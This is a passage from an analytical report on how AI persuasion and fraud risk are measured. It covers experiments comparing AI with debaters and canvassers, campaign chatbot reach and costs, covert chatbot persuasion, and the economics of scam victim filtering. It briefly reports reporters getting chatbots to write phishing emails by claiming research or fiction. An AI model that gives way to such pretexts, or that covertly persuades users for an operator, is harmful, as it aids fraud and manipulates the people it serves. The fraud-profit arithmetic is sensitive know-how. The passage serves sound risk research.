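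| Same test, per email | Click | 12 of 268 | 4.5% | 3–8% |
| Gressel and colleagues, AI partner | Harmless app | 10 of 22 | 45.5% | 27–65% |
| Same test, human partner | Harmless app | 4 of 22 | 18.2% | 7–39% |

No one lost money in any of these experiments, so they don't measure fraud losses. National statistics do, but they rarely show what AI contributed.

### Persuasion against experts

Persuasion experiments can be much larger, since changing someone's opinion of a policy in a survey is cheap and usually harmless. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with skilled people. It appeared in June 2026, and a November revision reports a follow-up survey from September. It covers four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

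The first three experiments covered British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. They talked with either a leading AI model or a human persuader and did not know which. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Effects are differences in average rating from this control group. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 and the rest did not move, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed their minds.

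The researchers used five human comparison groups: 132 ordinary people, 87 people who had done well in a four-round online persuasion tournament, 56 debaters who had competed at world championship level, 43 such debaters after coaching, and 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at important moments. The canvassers had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The persuaders could win cash bonuses of up to £1,000, and the experts had time to prepare.

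The AI beat the debaters by 6.0 points and the canvassers by 5.9 (95% interval 4.3 to 7.5). No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's. Debaters and canvassers are a far more demanding comparison than the university recruits in the romance-baiting study, and the sample is large enough to establish the direction of the result.

As with phishing, the size of the effect depends on what would have happened without the AI. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and the AI by nearly 13. A campaign would therefore gain about 6 points per conversation by replacing its canvassers with AI, and about 13 by using AI to reach people nobody would otherwise have contacted. AI conversations could also replace leaflets or posts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues,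 2025), an earlier study with 76,977 participants, found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, a difference of about 3 points.

The number of persuaders also limits what the canvasser comparison can show. In the later donation test, only 18 canvassers, all from one firm, held over a thousand conversations. More conversations with the same 18 people would reveal little about other firms. The 2024 phishing study was an extreme case because it used only one expert email. That email went to 24 students, but a different expert might have written a much better or worse one.

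### The role of message volume

The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Because of this speed advantage, the researchers added a slowed-down AI to the second experiment, with delays and message lengths set to match the debaters'.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
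|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| Slowed-down AI | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

Slowing the AI removed its lead over the coached debaters. Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the slow or fast version, this is good evidence that speed and length together caused much of the advantage. The researchers favour a more specific explanation, that the AI persuades by packing in factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. These figures are correlations among groups that also differed in other ways, and the researchers do not claim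 to know why more claims would persuade. Participants may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that persuades them.

The AI's lead therefore depends on the medium. On a platform where people exchange short texts, a 294-word reply would look odd, and the slowed-down AI may be the better guide to harm. Human persuaders could also perform differently outside the study. The researchers disabled copying and pasting and stopped persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply, to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. Real propagandists and fraudsters don't face these restrictions. A former worker in a scam compound told Gressel and colleagues that the job was largely pasting in prepared dialogue.

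### The donation test

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation with an AI or one of the 18 canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The AI group had 1,528 people, the canvasser group had 1,019 and the control group had 341.

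The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, hence the claim that AI was more than three times as effective. The difference of 14.7 pence is well established, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1. The ratio is much less certain, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the difference is held at 14.7 pence, the AI would be about eleven times as effective as the canvassers at the lower limit and a little over twice as effective at the upper limit.

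A donation is better evidence about behaviour than a rating, but participants were only deciding what to do with a pound the researchers had just given them. The appeal was also for a real charity, and Hackenburg and colleagues list high-stakes decisions among the questions they could not answer with their study.

### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 the researchers contacted all the participants again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the AI's effect and the humans' had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

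The follow-up was not part of the original registered plan, but people returned at similar rates from the AI and human groups, and the AI's lead remained after adjusting for those who did not return. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Although the two studies used different models and participants, together they suggest that most of the loss happens in the first weeks and that a small part of the effect can last for most of a year.

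Applying the immediate figure to an election ten months away would overstate the effect on opinion almost sevenfold. For a conversation the day before the vote, the appropriate estimate would be close to the full 12.9 points. These studies involved only one or a few conversations per issue, so it remains unclear whether frequent conversations would sustain the effect.

The researchers also detected no remaining effect on donations, from either the AI or the canvassers, when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. A charity may therefore need a new appeal for each gift. Short-lived persuasion can have little effect on a distant election, but it can still do lasting harm through fraud, because a victim who believes a story for one afternoon can transfer money that never comes back.

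### Opinions and actions

Most persuasion studies measure only opinions, so readers must assume that actions follow. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption with real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

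A conversation averaging seven minutes raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, or about 13 and 20 more signatures per 100 participants. AI can clearly affect actions of this kind as well as opinions.

But the versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the effects on support for the petition and on signing had a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for getting signatures, which let the model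 combine all the strategies, raised signing by 23.7 points.

The researchers suggest that persuading and mobilising are different processes. Opinions changed most among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose most among those who did. A supporter who rated the petition 7 out of 7 beforehand cannot rate it any higher, but may still need prompting to sign. An experiment that recorded only opinions would miss any effect on that person. The researchers checked for such ceiling effects and concluded that they did not explain the whole pattern.

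These correlations are weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight points, 0.18 has an interval from −0.60 to 0.79. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which makes a relationship harder to detect. It is safer to conclude that ranking models or scripts by their effect on opinions is an unreliable way to predict which will produce the most action. The AI changed both opinions and behaviour in these experiments, so the weak correlations don't mean that an AI that changes opinions has no effect on behaviour.

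The AI had less effect on other actions in the first experiment. Participants donated an extra 4.9% of their study bonus. When they could click up to 100 times to earn money for the organisation, the AI added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers excluded the child-poverty petition. The units differ too much for a neat comparison, but an estimate for one action evidently cannot be used to predict the effect on another, let alone on transferring a pension.

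### Ratings of persuasiveness

A cheaper method is to ask people, or another AI model, how persuasive a message seems, rather than measure whether it changes opinions. But a rating is only a guess about the message's effect. People may call a message persuasive because they already agree with it, or because it resembles what they expect a persuasive message to look like. Testers usually want to know which of two messages will change more minds, and that is not necessarily the higher-rated one, even if the people who like a message most are also the ones who change their minds.

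Some evidence does support using people's ratings of how effective a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 sets of results, found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after correcting for measurement error. It concludes that ratings are useful for developing campaigns. If the same correlation held between messages, and both measures followed bell curves, the higher-rated of two messages would be the more effective one roughly 63 times in 100. That is perhaps good enough for discarding the worst drafts of a health leaflet, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many people a message will influence, because a correlation doesn't show how much attitudes change. The result also concerns attitudes, and the petition experiments suggest that attitudes are an uncertain guide to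 action.

Ratings can correctly show the direction of a difference when it is large. In the donation test, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about its methods, and it did raise more money. But the AI had instructions to use only one of the seven methods the questions covered. Hackenburg and colleagues think the uniformly high scores may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so the scores can't show which method worked.

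Automated tests often use a model instead of people to rate the messages or play the person being persuaded. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine such tests on the same 15 models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Among the eight tests that gave consistent results when repeated on different items, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25. Random error is unlikely to explain so much disagreement, so the tests probably don't all measure the same ability.

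One reason is that the tests score a refusal as zero, so a capable model that declines to play a con artist looks like a poor persuader. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that refusals, which occurred mostly on manipulation tasks, lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Counting refusals as failures measures how the model behaves as released. Researchers who want to measure what it can do once someone gets past its safeguards should leave refusals out, and for fraud that is often the relevant measure. The Reuters reporters overcame most of the chatbots' refusals by saying the emails were for research or a novel.

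## Estimating how many people are reached

In the persuasion experiments described so far, participants agreed to hold a conversation before anyone tried to change their minds. A political campaign first has to find people and get their attention, and most of those it contacts ignore it.

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps: a person must receive a message before they can accept or reject it. In the harm equation, reach (r) corresponds to receiving the message, and the success rate (s) corresponds to accepting it.

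Paid experiments skip the first step to keep the required sample small. If researchers sent their message to strangers and only 1% engaged with it, the average difference between the treatment and control groups would be a hundredth as large as if everyone had engaged. They would need about 10,000 times as many people to detect it, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. Paying people to take part makes s affordable to measure. But it also sets r to 100%, so anyone who applies the measured effect to a whole electorate assumes that everyone in it will engage with the message.

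### How much reach and persuasiveness vary

Tappin and colleagues argue in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that most research concentrates on how persuasive messages are, which matters less than how many people see them. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience therefore usually has more influence than a highly persuasive message with a typical audience. For example, an advert that persuades 0.1% of 20 million viewers changes 20,000 minds, while an advert five times as persuasive with 200,000 viewers changes 1,000.

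Experiments on AI fit this argument fairly well. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. In their first experiment, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, about 1.5 times the 13.5 points for a short campaign video. The most persuasive chatbot raised it by 22.4 points, 1.2 times the 18.8 points for the least persuasive. In the earlier comparison by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 52% more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4.5, the stronger of the two models they compared this way. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that even the AI that beat professional canvassers at raising donations was only about three times as effective as the canvassers.

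Audiences vary much more. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of reaching American voters. The possible audiences range from about 110,000 people on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, to 42 million on YouTube, about 380 times as many.

### The cost of a conversation

Chen and colleagues began with two survey experiments, each with just over 5,000 people. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that immigrants without legal status should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The teacher and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks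 later. The second experiment used real adverts of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer model and three issues, and again neither the adverts nor the chatbot was consistently more persuasive.

The researchers then tried to recruit people for conversations outside the experiments, in three ways:

- **An ordinary advert on Meta's platforms.** It cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. There were 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot.
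- **A Meta advert offering $1 for a conversation.** It cost $96.35, plus $168 in gift cards, and 8,253 people saw it. Of the 248 who took the survey, 102 wrote to the chatbot at least once and 73 at least twice. In most of these conversations the person said nothing, so the only text was the chatbot's opening question.
- **Prolific.** Each conversation cost about $2.39, including the participant's payment and the platform's fees.

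The cost of persuading one person is the cost of a conversation divided by the share of conversations that persuade someone. With the ordinary advert, each conversation cost $3.68, including 5 cents to run the model. Assuming the five-week effect of 5 percentage points, that is $3.68 / 0.05 = $74 per persuaded voter. The same calculation gives $53 for the paid advert and $48 for Prolific. The $53 figure counts everyone who wrote to the chatbot at least once, and counting only people who wrote at least twice raises it to $73.

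A "persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports the tuition policy in a survey. Votes for candidates are probably harder to change. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that campaign adverts move vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Nearly all of the $3.68 is spent on getting someone to talk. Running the model accounts for just over 1%, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing.

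Chen and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the paid advert reached 130 million people, roughly half of all American adults. The rate of two-statement conversations was 73 / 8,253 = 0.88%, so the calculation is:

130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 persuaded voters

The estimate of 57,000 voters is about 0.04% of the 130 million people who would see the advert. Chance error in the response rate matters little, since the rate's 95% interval of 0.70% to 1.11% gives between 46,000 and 72,000 voters. A larger uncertainty is whether the next 130 million people would respond like the first 8,253. The researchers think 57,000 may be an upper limit, because a university ran the adverts and universities tend to get higher survey response rates than other organisations. Prolific participants also engaged with the chatbot more than the people who came through Meta, so the 5-point effect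 may be too high for a campaign.

### Replacing a 1% field ratio with 14%

To compare chatbots with advertising, Chen and colleagues needed a field ratio for adverts. Participants in their experiment had to watch the video and were told to pay attention, unlike someone waiting for a YouTube advert to finish. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of the video's immediate effect would remain one day after someone saw it in a real campaign, as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, and answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

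The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, noting that real campaigns often have very small effects and that experts tend to overestimate persuasion. This gave adverts an effect of 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 percentage points. At $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents per view, the cost per persuaded voter is $0.05 / 0.0005 = $100. The researchers used a field ratio of 100% for the chatbot.

Both assumptions favour the chatbot. They make sense in a test of whether AI could possibly be cheaper, which is why Chen and colleagues call this a bounding exercise, but the result is easy to mistake for a best guess. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites the journal version's nearly identical range of $48 to $75 in support of the idea that persuasion is now "dirt cheap", at least in theory. His main argument, that attention is the bottleneck, fits the recalculated figures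 better:

| Field ratio for adverts | Field ratio for conversations | Cost by advert | Cost by chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | $100 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| 60% | 100% | $1.67 | $48–74 |
| 14% | 14% | $7 | $341–526 |

Using the experts' median answer, advertising is about seven to ten times cheaper per persuaded voter than the chatbot, even if the chatbot loses none of its effect outside the experiment. A month of YouTube adverts seen by 42 million people would cost $2.1 million and persuade about 294,000, compared with 21,000 in the original calculation. That is about $7 per persuaded voter, or between 39 cents and $1.16 at the prices Google quotes, $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. These figures may be too optimistic about adverts, because the experts predicted the effect one day later and the calculation applies their ratio to a five-week effect. The $7 estimate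 is also weak because the experts' answers differ by a factor of 60.

The comparison depends mainly on how much more persuasive a conversation is than an advert view in ordinary conditions. A conversation costs $2.39 to $3.68 and an advert view costs 5 cents, so a conversation has to be 48 to 74 times as persuasive to be worth its price. If adverts keep 1% of their effect in those conditions, conversations are worth their price if they keep at least half to three-quarters of theirs. If adverts keep 14%, each conversation would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 percentage points, far above the 5 points in the experiment. The gain from newer models, 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video, is far too small to close that gap.

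The right field ratio is probably higher for conversations than for adverts, because someone typing replies is at least paying attention. It is probably still below 100%, because many of the people from Meta wrote very little. If it were 14%, the projection of 57,000 voters would fall to about 8,000.

The 1% assumption also limits Tappin and colleagues' argument. If the field ratio is 1% for adverts and 100% for conversations, a conversation in the field is 100 times as persuasive as an advert view, although the two had similar effects in the experiment. Persuasiveness could vary as much as exposure between a message people can ignore and a conversation they have chosen, even if exposure varies more among adverts or among posts on the same platform.

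### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A company that secretly instructed its own chatbot to argue for a policy could reach the chatbot's existing users without paying for advertising. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in a field experiment with 3,160 people.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1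 and 21 percentage points.

The covert effect was about a tenth of the open one on the attitude scale and about a twentieth in percentage points. These ratios don't isolate the effect of the setting, because the chatbot's behaviour changed too. Still, they show how misleading it would be to apply the result of an open conversation to all chatbot users.

The small effect is also imprecise. A plain comparison of two groups' final attitudes would have a standard error of at least 0.036, larger than the effect, however the 3,160 people were divided. Adjusting for people's earlier views could perhaps halve that error. Even then, the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate, though sampling error could not plausibly explain the gap between the estimate and 0.36.

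Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is convincing if "the risk" means the experimental effect multiplied by the number of chatbot users, since that calculation wrongly assumes that every user has such a conversation. The measured effect could still be right for the users who do.

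### When a small effect could still matter

A small effect can change many minds if it applies to enough people. If a chatbot has a billion users and half of them oppose a policy its operator wants to promote, covertly shifting those opponents by 1 percentage point would convert 5 million people. If the operator instead invited the same 500 million opponents to an openly persuasive conversation and 0.88% responded, as in the paid Meta test, about 4.4 million would talk. With a 21-point effect, roughly 930,000 of them would change their minds. Covert persuasion would convert about five times as many people, despite its much smaller effect per person, because it reaches every opponent. The open conversation would have to reach nearly 5% of opponents to match it.

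This calculation supports Tappin and colleagues' point about exposure, but it assumes that one company could run the campaign in every country, on a policy that mattered in all of them, without anyone noticing. The experiment also moved people away from their existing views, whichever side they were on. A propagandist wants to move people in one direction and gains much less from those who already agree, so the example counts only half the users. The covert effect is also uncertain enough that the 5 million could be near zero or 10 million.

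A more aggressive operator might have the chatbot bring up the policy itself. Whether this would help depends on why the measured effect was so small. As an invented example, suppose only a tenth of users raised the subject, and each of their views shifted by 0.34 standard deviations. The average shift across all users would be 0.034, as in the experiment, and raising the subject with everyone could increase it tenfold. But if nearly everyone heard the arguments and their views barely shifted, more arguments might only annoy them. An experiment that randomly varied how often the chatbot raised the policy would distinguish these explanations.

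A chatbot's persuasive effect also depends on its instructions. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no persuasive effect from ordinary informational conversations, but a clear one when researchers told the model to argue for a side. So a measurable political leaning in a chatbot does not by itself show that its users are changing their minds. Someone who controls the instructions could make a chatbot more persuasive than the average deployed one.

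People may also seek out political conversations, especially on questions where they hold no view. Higher Ground Labs' *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026) cites a poll in which 15% of voters planned to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Higher Ground Labs invests in campaign technology, so it has an interest in the finding, and people do not always do what they plan. If 15% of voters had a conversation as persuasive as the open one in the eight-week experiment, the average shift would be about 3 percentage points, three times the covert effect. That estimate is far too high for current chatbots, because most do not openly argue for a candidate, but the 15% figure shows that reach can rise well above 1% without any advertising.

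California's primary for governor had 61 candidates, and one voter uploaded his ballot to Claude because he found the choice overwhelming. He probably had no settled opinion about most of the candidates. Velez and colleagues' experiment cannot show how far such a voter would move, because its chatbot argued against views people already held. Chen and colleagues' second experiment gives only a weak hint that people with less firm views move further. Its chatbot moved opinion by 20 points on college fees, 12.5 on the minimum wage and 6 on which toilets transgender people may use. People may have held firmer views about the last two issues, but three issues are too few to tell, and the arguments differed in quality.

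A campaign can also influence these conversations without controlling the chatbot. Practitioners who monitored chatbots during the California primary found that the chatbots constantly cited the state's official page of candidate statements. Only one of the four candidates for governor they tracked had submitted a statement. For the other three, a statement of a few hundred words might have reached more voters than another advert, though nobody measured whether the one candidate's statement changed any votes.

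### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 elections

Campaigns have tried talking to voters through AI for several years. According to the Social Science Research Council, three candidates in the 2024 presidential election used chatbots that imitated them, and a candidate for Pennsylvania's legislature used a synthetic voice to call voters. All four received a lot of press coverage but lost.

By 2026, text messaging was the more common method. A campaign sends a short message, usually written by a person, and an AI system takes over if the voter replies. Voters don't have to find the chatbot themselves, so texting is a good test of whether the low response to Chen and colleagues' adverts was specific to adverts.

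The largest documented case comes from Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Over 10,000 of them, about 0.9%, replied. A five-week effect of 5 points would mean about 500 changed minds, and the 21 points from the eight-week experiment about 2,100. Both figures assume that everyone who replied had a real conversation. Taylor won easily, so the result cannot show whether the texts helped.

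NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* quotes similar numbers from Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting. The firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. A partner at the firm said that 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures can be consistent if campaigns text the same people several times, or if the firm doesn't count every reply as a conversation. Anyone using them to estimate harm should decide which denominator to use, because the choice changes the estimated reach by up to a factor of about twelve.

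| Invitation | Contacted | Engaged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advert | 14,523 accounts | 55 wrote at least once | 0.4% |
| Meta advert offering $1 | 8,253 people | 102 wrote at least once | 1.2% |
| Same advert | 8,253 people | 73 wrote at least twice | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin texts | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 replied | 0.9% |
| Vector Political texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |

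Starting a conversation by text may not be much cheaper than starting one through an ad, either. Assuming each text cost 3 cents, a reply in Wisconsin would have cost $3.30, about the same as a conversation through Meta.

The practice grew during the year. Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin chatbot, told NPR that it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and aimed for more than 100 in 2026. By late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described a growing number of congressional campaigns using such systems, sometimes to change minds and sometimes only to record what voters cared about. A campaign that only wants to record voters' concerns may be satisfied with a response that would be useless for persuasion.

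After the November elections, *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that AI's success in experiments had not carried over to real politics. It cites a campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed for an hour or more. That is about 2 to 3 long conversations per 1,000 targeted voters, which is good evidence of low reach.

His evidence from the results is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, Republicans did about 90% of that spending, and Democrats still beat their polls by about four points in key races. But the failure of AI-generated adverts is little evidence about conversations with chatbots, and many other things affect elections, including what rival campaigns do. If texting shifts opinion by a few hundredths of a percentage point across everyone contacted, as the Wisconsin figures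 suggest, the effect is too small to detect with polls that miss by four points. The election results count against large effects on the whole electorate, but they don't show whether a chatbot persuades nobody or is persuasive but hardly anyone answers it.

New rules could lower reach further. Campaigns in North Dakota and California must say in their first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human teacher. That suggests disclosure has little effect on acceptance, but those participants were already taking part in a paid survey, whereas a stranger can ignore a text on learning that a machine sent it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting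 them, reports penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. But imagined reactions are a poor measure of reply rates, which campaigns could measure directly by randomly varying the first message.

Measuring persuasion in a real campaign is harder. Texting a random half of the voters and then surveying everyone would require about 19 million people in each half, at Wisconsin's response rate and an effect of 5 points. A campaign could instead randomise only the people who reply, giving some a persuasive conversation and others neutral information about where to vote. About 1,000 survey answers from each group would give a reasonable chance of detecting a 5-point difference. The campaign could then multiply that difference by the reply rate to estimate the effect on everyone contacted, with both figures measured among real voters.

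## Counting attempts, suitable victims and harm that would happen anyway

Projecting losses from a fraud demonstration requires three base rates that the test can't supply: how many attempts fraudsters make, how many people in the population would pay, and how much fraud would happen without AI. A political campaign can work out how many conversations a given reply rate will bring because it knows how many texts it has sent, but nobody has the equivalent count for fraud. The available figures for all three base rates are poor, and errors in them can easily outweigh any error in the measured success rate.

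### Reports are not attempts

Counts of phishing usually start with emails that somebody reported. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on 3.8 million reported emails that members of the Anti-Phishing Working Group submitted between June 2025 and June 2026. That would mean 3.8 billion attempts if people report one phishing email in 1,000, or 380 billion if they report one in 100,000. Removing duplicates and incomplete messages, which left 2.9 million emails, makes sense for studying what the emails contain. But an identical email sent to a new person is another attempt, so the smaller figure is an even worse guide to N.

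Complaints to the police have a similar problem. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) in 2024, with losses of over $70 million, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 191,561 complaints and losses of $216 million for 2025. Complaints fell by 1% while losses roughly tripled. These totals could mean that fraudsters sent fewer emails that worked better, that a few victims lost unusually large sums, or that people who lost nothing stopped complaining.

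Bulk email cost almost nothing to send even before AI. The expensive part of many frauds comes after someone replies, when a worker has to keep the conversation going.

### Herley's argument about false positives

In an online catalogue of scam emails offering a share of a hidden fortune, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that naming Nigeria helps the scammer by driving away the many people who have heard of the "Nigerian scam".

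Herley treats the fraudster's problem as separating viable victims, who will pay if the fraudster makes the effort, from false positives, who take up the fraudster's time and never pay. The opening email acts as a filter because its wording affects who replies. A more believable email would bring in more victims, but also so many false positives that the fraudster would earn less overall.

With P as the payment before costs, Herley's formula becomes:

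profit per person contacted = d × t × P − (d × t + (1 − d) × f) × C

Here d is the share of people who are viable victims, t is the share of viable victims who pass the filter, f is the share of everyone else who passes it, and C is the cost of engaging one person.

Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, of whom 100 (1 in 10,000) are viable. The filter selects half of them (50) and 1% of everyone else (9,999). The fraudster engages all 10,049 and collects $2,000 from each of the 50 viable people, or $100,000 in total, which is about $10 per engagement. If each engagement costs $20 in labour, the fraudster loses about $101,000. If AI cuts that cost to $1, the fraudster makes about $90,000, even though the AI is no more persuasive than the worker it replaced.

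If each engagement costs $20, this scheme loses money, so a sensible fraudster would write a more outlandish email instead. The table adds two more invented filters. The strict one catches 10% of viable people and 0.05% of the rest, while the loose one catches 80% of viable people and 10% of the rest.

| Filter | Victims | People engaged | Victims' losses | Profit at $20 each | Profit at $1 each | Profit at 10 cents each |
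|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 510 | $20,000 | $9,800 | $19,500 | $19,900 |
| Medium | 50 | 10,049 | $100,000 | −$101,000 | $90,000 | $99,000 |
| Loose | 80 | 100,070 | $160,000 | −$1.84 million | $60,000 | $150,000 |

The most profitable filter is the strict one when the cost is $20, the medium one at $1 and the loose one at 10 cents. As the cost falls, victims' losses rise from $20,000 to $160,000, but the success rate per person engaged falls from 2% to 0.08% because the fraudster can afford to talk to many people who will never pay. Anyone tracking only the success rate would think the fraud was becoming less dangerous.

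A demonstration that tests an AI and a human on the same volunteers doesn't measure this change in who is worth attacking. The AI could even perform worse than the human in the test but cause more harm in practice. If it persuaded only half of the viable victims it engaged, it would still claim 25 victims using the medium filter at $1, compared with 10 for the human using the strict filter.

In Herley's model, the best filter depends on the ratio of non-viable to viable people, multiplied by the cost of an engagement and divided by the gain from a success. Cutting the cost to a twentieth therefore has nearly the same effect on whom to engage as making viable victims twenty times as common. When this combined quantity falls from 11 to 1 in one of Herley's examples, the share of viable people worth engaging rises from 34% to 82%.

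Cheap conversations also make fraud less risky for the fraudster. If one conversation in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $1 each, the same money buys 10,000 conversations, and the chance of finding no victim falls below 1 in 20,000.

Herley also points out that to learn how to recognise likely victims, fraudsters need many examples of people who paid, but when victims are rare, they can't find many until they can recognise them. He concludes that some frauds with very few viable victims pose no economic threat. AI could weaken that conclusion, since a fraudster who can run thousands of failed conversations gets the examples along the way.

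Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on success rates. It suggests that inexperienced scammers may copy a familiar format and usually fail, while a smaller number of emails that don't mention Nigeria make more money. This is a fair criticism of Herley's explanation for the wording, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of false positives, which applies to any fraud in which each conversation takes time or money.

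The arithmetic depends on numbers nobody has measured well. Herley guesses that the share of people who are viable victims of the Nigerian scam is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 or even lower. At 1 in 100,000, an engagement in the medium scheme is worth $1, so the AI version would only break even. The example also leaves out rival fraudsters pursuing the same people.

Cheaper conversation should matter most for frauds that need a lot of it. Park and colleagues found that 73% of recent phishing emails asked the recipient to follow a link, which requires little work from the criminal. But among emails about fake invoices, the share asking for contact offline, often by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% in 2025. A test that counts clicks would miss these offline scams, where replacing a human worker saves the most.

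### Why most feasible attacks never happen

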